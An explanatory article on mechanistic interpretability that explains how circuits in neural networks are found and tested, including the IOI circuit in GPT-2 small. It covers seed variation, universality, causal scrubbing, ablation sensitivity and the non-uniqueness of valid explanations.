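# Completeness of mechanistic explanations of neural networks across training runs

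## What a mechanistic explanation is and what a new training run changes

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. Engineers choose how a network learns but do not write the procedure it ends up following, so that procedure has to be recovered from the trained network. Most published explanations describe a single network from one training run. Training the same design on the same data from a different random starting point usually produces a network that performs about as well but has different internal parts. Given these differences, it is an open question how much an explanation of the first network establishes and what would justify calling it complete.

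### Units, features and circuits

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple calculations in units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The weights start out random. Training passes examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

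Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Neurons and attention heads are both *units*, meaning parts of the architecture that exist before training. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network learns to represent during training. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious property in common. Because such neurons exist, researchers often look for a feature along a *direction*, a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer, which may respond to one property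 alone even when no single neuron does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour.

A *circuit* is a set of units or features, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part. The wheel and window features, the car neuron and the weights that connect them form a circuit.

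Claims like these can be checked. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that the curve neurons detect curves. Images they generated to excite the neurons showed curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron stopped firing as its neighbour started. They also read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights and used it to set the weights of an artificial detector by hand, which nearly reproduced the originals' behaviour. However, they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

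### What a seed controls

Computers produce "random" numbers from a generator that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. In training, the seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brings together ten training runs at each of five language-model sizes. The code, data and training settings were kept the same, while the seed changed the initial weights and data order.

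Either source of randomness, the starting weights or the data order, is enough by itself to make training runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment with separate seeds for each source in a 300-million-parameter language model. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) across runs was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each group had five models, so these figures are rough, but fixing one source did not halve the spread.

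Training runs differ little when every random draw is fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 such retrainings of an image generator, where the only remaining source of variation was tiny rounding differences from the order in which the processors added numbers. The standard deviation of the image-quality score fell from 0.438 to 0.047, below the noise in measuring the score.

### Two hidden units, written three ways

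Some of what a new seed changes makes no difference to anything. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

- first unit: ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)
- second unit: ReLU(3*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- output: 4 × (first unit) − 3 × (second unit)

On the input (1, 2), the first unit gives 1 + 4 = 5, the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is 20 − 3 = 17. The output is still 17 if the two units swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, or if the first unit's incoming weights are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved.

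| Version | First unit: in / out | Second unit: in / out | Activations on (1, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) / 4 | (3, −1) / −3 | 5 and 1 | 17 |
| Units swapped | (3, −1) / −3 | (1, 2) / 4 | 1 and 5 | 17 |
| First unit rescaled | (2, 4) / 2 | (3, −1) / −3 | 10 and 1 | 17 |

The agreement holds on every input. Swapping two neurons only changes the order of two terms in a sum. Rescaling works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*, so multiplying the incoming weights by *c* multiplies the neuron's output by *c*, and dividing the outgoing weight by *c* cancels this. If the neuron has a bias, the bias scales with the incoming weights. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) note in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering works whatever function the neurons share, while rescaling fails for curved functions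 such as tanh and the sigmoid. They also prove that, within a broad class of regular maps, only these two operations and their combinations preserve a ReLU network's function at every setting of the weights.

Some parameter settings can still be equivalent even though no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a single unit with an incoming weight of zero, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1.

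A layer of *n* units can be ordered in *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 ways, so ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. The counts for separate layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units. The network computes the same function under every ordering, and Ainsworth et al. write that only the seed determines which one a training run reaches.

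This is why "neuron 7" doesn't identify the same neuron across runs. Every position in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution, so position 7 is no more likely than position 300 to become the curve detector. A neuron's activation has no fixed scale either, since the same unit outputs 5 in one version of the little network and 10 in another. Attention head numbers are also arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that head 1 of layer 4 tracks noun phrases, and points out that there is basically no reason to expect this of head 1 after retraining. The layer number may carry over, because layers come in a real order. Barez and colleagues note that in other places, such as the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, no operation singles out the individual axes, so even rotating the whole space can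 leave the computation intact.

### When the difference is real

If a new seed only reordered and rescaled a network's units, an explanation of one network would apply to all of them once the units were matched. Matching units does remove part of the difference between runs. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers separately, reordered the units of one to match the other, and blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For one family of classifiers on a small-image benchmark, the blends did no worse than the networks they came from. But the test measures error on the task, and two networks could pass it without having the same features throughout.

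Relabelling cannot account for all the differences between training runs, because relabelled copies of a network give the same answer to every question, whereas retrained networks learn different functions and answer some questions differently. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size trained from different seeds had generally consistent accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

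For example, suppose the little network's training data contain only positive inputs in which *x*₂ is more than three times *x*₁. The second unit always outputs zero on these inputs, so the network computes 4*x*₁ + 8*x*₂. A different network, with one unit that reads only *x*₁ (outgoing weight 4) and another that reads only *x*₂ (outgoing weight 8), gives the same output on all of these inputs, including 44 on (1, 5). But reordering or rescaling units can't turn one network into the other, and their outputs can differ outside the training data. On (1, 2), the little network gives 17 and the other gives 20.

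Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, produced the same situation in trained transformers. Their networks had to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. When tested on incorrectly nested strings with equal counts, some networks accepted them, as a counter would, and others rejected them. A small third group judged them by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a shortcut these networks did not apply to familiar strings. The number of layers and the training settings most influenced which rule a network followed, but the seed also had an effect among networks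 with two or three layers.

Networks that followed the same rule could also differ inside. Many of them had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke. Usually such a head changed what it attended to depending on how the string ended, but in a minority of networks it always attended to the violations. Networks can therefore differ in at least two ways. They can use different algorithms, or they can carry out the same rule with different parts.

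### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis concerns how far real differences go. Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a couple of low-level visual features, including the curve detectors, that they had seen in four image-classifier designs and in networks they trained from scratch. They wrote that if the claim holds in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few socially important networks one at a time and hope that these stop changing every year. If the truth is somewhere in between, only some lessons would transfer between networks.

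The hypothesis covers different architectures and tasks as well as different seeds, so changing only the seed is its least demanding test. A feature that doesn't reappear under that change is a poor candidate for the periodic table of features.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, divided the universality hypothesis in two. *Strong universality* holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* holds that common principles govern the solutions, so separately trained networks draw on one family of features and circuits, but which of these a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. Their results, from small networks trained on a single kind of mathematical task, supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. Barez and colleagues draw the line differently, between networks that share an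 algorithm and networks whose internal representations also converge. Under either definition, weak universality would let a researcher know the options in advance, but they would still have to look inside a given network to find out which one it had learned.

### Two comparisons that look alike

"Do we get the same explanation twice?" can mean two things. One is whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads, which Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Answering this requires comparing separately trained networks, and any answer is a fact about training.

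Researchers can also try to explain the same network twice, with every weight frozen. The second attempt might use another method, or the same method with another seed, since some interpretability tools are themselves trained. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as sums of a few directions, which researchers then interpret as features. If the two attempts disagree, a change in the network cannot be the cause. The method may be unreliable, or the network may have more than one valid description. Barez and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a direction, found by researchers, that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding this direction does not show that it is the only structure that represents refusal, or that it represents all of refusal.

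If sparse autoencoders trained on networks A and B yield different lists of features, the networks may differ, or the tool may produce a new list each time it runs. Running the tool twice on network A shows how much disagreement to expect when the network is held constant. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence about training.

### What "complete" can mean

People who call an explanation complete, or complain that it is not, may have any of three questions in mind.

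One question is whether an explanation of a particular behaviour leaves anything out. A researcher may correctly show that one block of a language model retrieves facts about Paris but miss other pathways that contribute to the same answers. *Circuit completeness* means that the circuit includes everything relevant to the behaviour. Researchers test for it by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full network and comparing the effects.

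Another is *coverage*, which is how much of the network's computation the explanation accounts for. In the small network above, the second unit is inactive when *x*₂ is more than three times *x*₁, so an explanation that mentions only the first unit leaves nothing out for those inputs, but it still describes only one of the two units. A large language model has many behaviours, so even a flawless explanation of one may cover very little of the model's computation.

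Whether the account holds for other training runs depends on how it is worded. "The first unit produces the output" becomes false if the units change places. "A unit that computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ produces the output" remains true after reordering, but it is false of the network that reads the two inputs separately, even though that network gives identical outputs on the training data. "The network computes 4*x*₁ + 8*x*₂" is true of both networks on those data, but it does not describe a mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

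## How a circuit is found and tested in one network

Much of the vocabulary for circuits in language models, and several of the standard tests, come from an early study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but later researchers have kept returning to this circuit, often to identify flaws in how it was tested.

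A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's and averaging the difference over sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

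### Locating heads by patching

*Patching* means running a model on one input while swapping in some activations recorded on another. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The copy has the same grammar but no right answer. If replacing a head's output on the original with its output on the copy lowers the logit difference, the head was carrying information about which name to choose.

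A change to one head spreads through everything after it, so plain patching can't separate a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through other heads. *Path patching* tests one route at a time:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the chosen head set to its activation from the copy and every other head held at its original value. The MLP blocks (the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers) respond freely.
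3. Save what the receiver at the end of the route would now get. The receiver can be the final output or the input of a later head.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only what the receiver gets, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences and worked backwards from the output. In the first round, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number) greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so those two heads normally lower the right answer's score relative to the wrong one. The researchers next looked for heads that feed into the first three, and repeated this step back towards the input.

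Patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers also looked at where each head attends and what it writes. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to the indirect object, and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this on names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For these three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

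### From heads to an algorithm

An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position up to that point, and brings over information from the positions where the two match best. A head can therefore influence a later head by changing its query, which changes where the later head looks. The IOI circuit depends on this. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 heads into seven classes:

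| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
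| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

Without the last two classes, this is a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence, John.)

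The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in those heads' outputs from sentences altered to change one or both signals. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is intact, random or reversed. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of the name. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16 and the model chose "John".

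The algorithm discards repeated names, so a model that uses it should make more errors when Mary is mentioned twice. The researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

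The circuit explains how attention heads move information about names between positions, but it does not explain the MLP blocks, which were left running. Removing a single MLP block made little difference in most cases, but removing all except the first made the logit difference fall to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences from the same template. This *mean ablation* keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes whatever varies, such as which name it is. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when only the specified parts run normally.

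Faithfulness is measured by the gap between the model's performance, *F*(*M*), and the circuit's, *F*(*C*). This gap, |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and answers correctly if either one works. One copy alone is perfectly faithful, but the model uses both. The difference shows up when the copy named in the explanation is removed: the circuit is then empty and fails, while the model carries on with the other copy. Circuit completeness generalises this check. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

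|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

should be small, where ∖*K* means "with the parts in *K* removed".

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were all small. They then searched for sets with high scores by building *K* one head at a time. At each step, they picked a few heads at random and added the one that seemed most likely to widen the gap. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so the explanation is missing something relevant. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what these sets had in common.

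Minimality guards against padding. For each part *v* of the circuit there should be some set *K* of other parts for which

|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|

is large, meaning that *v* makes a difference once *K* is gone. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, which is lenient. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three in its class took the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, but for backup head 9.0 the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

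### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before now contributed most to the logit difference. Of the two negative heads, one now pushed less against the right answer and the other pushed towards it. The researchers kept the eight strongest of the newly important heads that did not already belong to another class, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers even in the intact model. The other four vary, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

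They suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this.

Backup heads make an incomplete circuit easy to mistake for a complete one, because they contribute little until other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by faithfulness alone it is the better explanation. But when the three name movers are removed from both the simple circuit and the model, the model loses 5% because its backup heads take over, while the simple circuit has no heads left to copy the name. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily exposed this weakness, but under the targeted search the full circuit did about as badly as the simple one. Adding eight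 backup heads fixed the failures that the researchers already understood, and further compensation of the same kind may explain the rest.

Any search that removes one head at a time can also underestimate a head's importance, because a backup head may take over its function.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call two other common tests necessity (performance should drop when the circuit is removed) and sufficiency (the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour). Sufficiency is close to faithfulness. A circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense. Suppose one part of a network detects the repeated name and feeds two interchangeable copying heads. A circuit made of the detector and one copying head works alone, and removing it stops the behaviour because the second copying head loses its input.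 The circuit passes both tests but omits the second head. Only removing the first copying head from both the circuit and the network reveals the omission.

### Causal scrubbing

These tests check whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not whether the parts do what the researchers say they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests the second claim. The researcher draws the proposed algorithm as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The test then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should be harmless if the diagram is right.

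Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Part C and the third number don't matter. Take the input (5, 6, 7):

1. Start at the output, which depends on D. On this input D should report "yes", so any other input with a "yes" will do in its place, such as (8, 0, 4).
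2. Move back to what feeds D. On (8, 0, 4), A should find a number above 3 and B should not. Take A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, and B's from any input whose second number is not.
3. Continue back to the inputs. Even within A, the second and third numbers can come from a random input, because A is supposed to ignore them.
4. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C, use the activation from a random input.
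5. Calculate the output from this patchwork, compare it with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), and average over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis is right, the network with replaced activations should perform as well as the original. Redwood takes the replacements from real inputs because the hypothesis claims that an activation carries no relevant information. Setting the activation to zero or to an average may give the network a value that doesn't normally occur, which can by itself hurt or help performance.

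The result is a percentage of loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − normal loss) × 100%

"Shuffled loss" is the network's error when its answers are randomly matched with the wrong inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not increase the network's error on average.

Redwood applied this test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The first of the hypothesis's three claims was about which heads pass which checks to the output, and the other two were about how those heads get their information. Testing the first claim together with one of the other two recovered 88% or 84% of the loss, depending on which was added, while testing all three recovered 72%. More detailed claims permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The team also tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer language model, in which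 a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. This account recovered 35% of the loss. A revised version, which let the heads match on three consecutive words and added some other routes for information, recovered 86%.

These percentages are hard to interpret, and a score of 72% doesn't mean that we understand 72% of the network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the same method, that the figure can exceed 100% or fall below zero and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Zero is also a low baseline. A network that gives confident random answers has a higher loss than one that gives uncertain ones, so scrubbed outputs can score above zero while containing no information about the answer.

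A wrong or incomplete hypothesis can also get a high score. Redwood's example is the negative name movers, which reduce performance on ordinary IOI sentences. Leaving them out of a hypothesis can make the remaining heads look more effective than they are, and this may hide the absence of other heads that help. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

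Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote some months later of being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. Shlegeris also wrote that the method had given mediocre results on the IOI circuit, and that probably nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. The team gave up interpretability research partly because of such results. Another researcher replied that they had run a similar test on small networks trained to do modular arithmetic, and that the published explanation had held up well.

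### Scores that depend on the ablation

Redwood's argument about zeros, averages and real activations matters for the IOI circuit's 87% score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method. They retested the IOI circuit with several reasonable variations. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Scores fell when they replaced averages with activations from a particular three-name sentence, and also when they ablated at every word position instead of only at positions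 outside the circuit's description.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by taking percentages first. An average can be close to 100% even when the matches on single sentences are poor. In the real data, the middle half of the sentences' percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

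Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the true algorithm was known. In one of these, a certain connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that only one kind of ablation is correct. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define that circuit and to search for it.

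On this view, "the circuit for IOI" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what replaces the rest of the model. Under mean ablation, the rest of the model is already set to produce a name, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name comes next. This view seems right and explains much of the disagreement between scores, but it doesn't explain why scores vary between sentences even when the ablation is fixed.

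Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has no unnecessary parts (minimality). They tested six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into models by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. For instance, a circuit for completing Python function documentation passed the minimality test, but in two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, which suggests that many of those connections were unnecessary.

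### Different prompts and different tasks

A circuit that works for one way of asking a question may not work for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For example, IOI had versions with two people and three people. In three models, they ran an automatic search for a circuit on each version, then tested each circuit on the other versions of the same task. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For the 21 IOI pairs, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. In GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues studied, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven IOI pairs.

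One-way transfer has more than one explanation. The circuit for a harder version may contain everything that an easier version needs, or the two mechanisms may be distinct and overlap in part. Some drops were steep all the same. In a task that asks what is in a named box, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 there and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every part of the circuit ablated.)

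The usual tests can miss that a circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mix of addition problems and the box questions. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had mostly combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues now group examples by which connections matter for each, then search for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanism changes.

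The opposite problem is that the same circuit may turn up for every task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. If circuits are specific to their tasks, removing a task's own circuit should reduce accuracy on that task more than removing the circuits of other tasks. They measured this difference in percentage points and called it the specificity gap.

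| Parts used to build the circuit | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's common circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were stable from one example to the next but barely specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks that probably do general work. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from example to example. A second search method produced the same contrast, though the gap for heads and blocks was larger (5.4 points). The two methods often chose different parts for the same task.

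The overlap between circuits depends on whether we count their parts or the connections between those parts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared both and found that circuits for different tasks often shared only 5% to 15% of their combined connections. They also found unfaithful circuits that contained mostly the right parts. Circuits for two tasks can use the same heads and blocks but connect them differently, so a large overlap in parts is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

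Overlap also varies with model size. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task about the colours of listed objects. In a preliminary check of larger GPT-2 models, the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. A finding that two tasks share heads may therefore not carry over to a larger model of the same family.

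### Circuits with proofs

All the scores so far come from samples, and a circuit that agrees with its network on a thousand inputs may disagree on the next. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) address this by proving agreement over a continuous region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to check whether any input in the region can make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The program works with bounds on each layer's outputs, so it covers infinitely many inputs without running each one. If it proves that no input can cause a larger difference, the circuit is certified for that region.

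The tests used small image classifiers and regions made up of slightly changed versions of given images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The new method reached 100%, as its design requires. Its circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19 image filters instead of 16 on one set of small photographs.

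A second kind of certificate addresses the dispute about ablation. It covers every combination of values that the rest of the network takes on inputs from a chosen region, rather than fixing those values at zero or an average. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard between 33% and 63% of the time. Researchers still have to choose the region, but the result no longer depends on a single replacement value.

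Hadad and colleagues also split minimality into four grades. They use a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts. Part 1 outputs *x*₂. Parts 2 and 3 both output *x*₁. Parts 4 and 5 both output yes if the two inputs differ and no otherwise, and part 6 always outputs no. The network outputs yes if an odd number of parts output yes, so its output always equals *x*₂.

| Grade | Requirement | Circuit that meets it |
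|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

In the toy network, a search that removes one part at a time can stop at parts 1, 2 and 3, even though parts 2 and 3 cancel out and could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions under which their certificates have this property. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure does not have it, since expanding the 13-head circuit to the full 26-head circuit widened the gap from 0.1 to 0.46. The toy network also has two subset-minimal circuits,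 part 1 alone and parts 2 and 4 together, so proving that a circuit works does not show that it is the only one.

The certificates also don't test whether a circuit is complete, because they always leave the full network intact. Searching for a small circuit can even make the result less complete. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one copy may agree with the full network on every input, and the smallest circuit will then leave out the other copy.

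The main obstacle is scale. Sampling took a fraction of a second per circuit, whereas certifying agreement over a region of inputs took 3 to 50 minutes on average, and certificates for ablation took up to 90 minutes. The networks came from the standard benchmarks for verification software, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models. They expect their method to apply to more models as verifiers improve.

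## Whether one network has a single correct explanation

More than one circuit in a network might pass the tests in the previous section, although researchers who find one usually call it "the circuit" for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation, to see how many were valid. Networks that had any valid explanation nearly always had several.

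### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if enough data would single out one set of values for its parameters. Suppose a researcher models a plant's growth as (*a* + *b*) millimetres per hour of sunlight, and the plant grows 5 millimetres per hour. Then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fit the data as well as *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call the explanation of a given behaviour identifiable if only one explanation passes a given set of tests.

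Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one gives more detail. The researchers therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same aim and simplified the network in the same way, but described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in both of the ways researchers use on larger models.

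One way to explain a network is to find its parts and then work out what they do. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone, and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by picking a cut-off and counting activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. They accepted a reading if every neuron's 0s and 1s followed from those of the neurons feeding into it.

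The other way is to propose an algorithm and search for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and tested every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate step. A location passed if replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input always produced the output the algorithm predicted.

| What could vary | How many passed |
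|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Readings of each circuit as logic gates | about 536 on average |
| Algorithms that match the network under intervention | both of the two tried |
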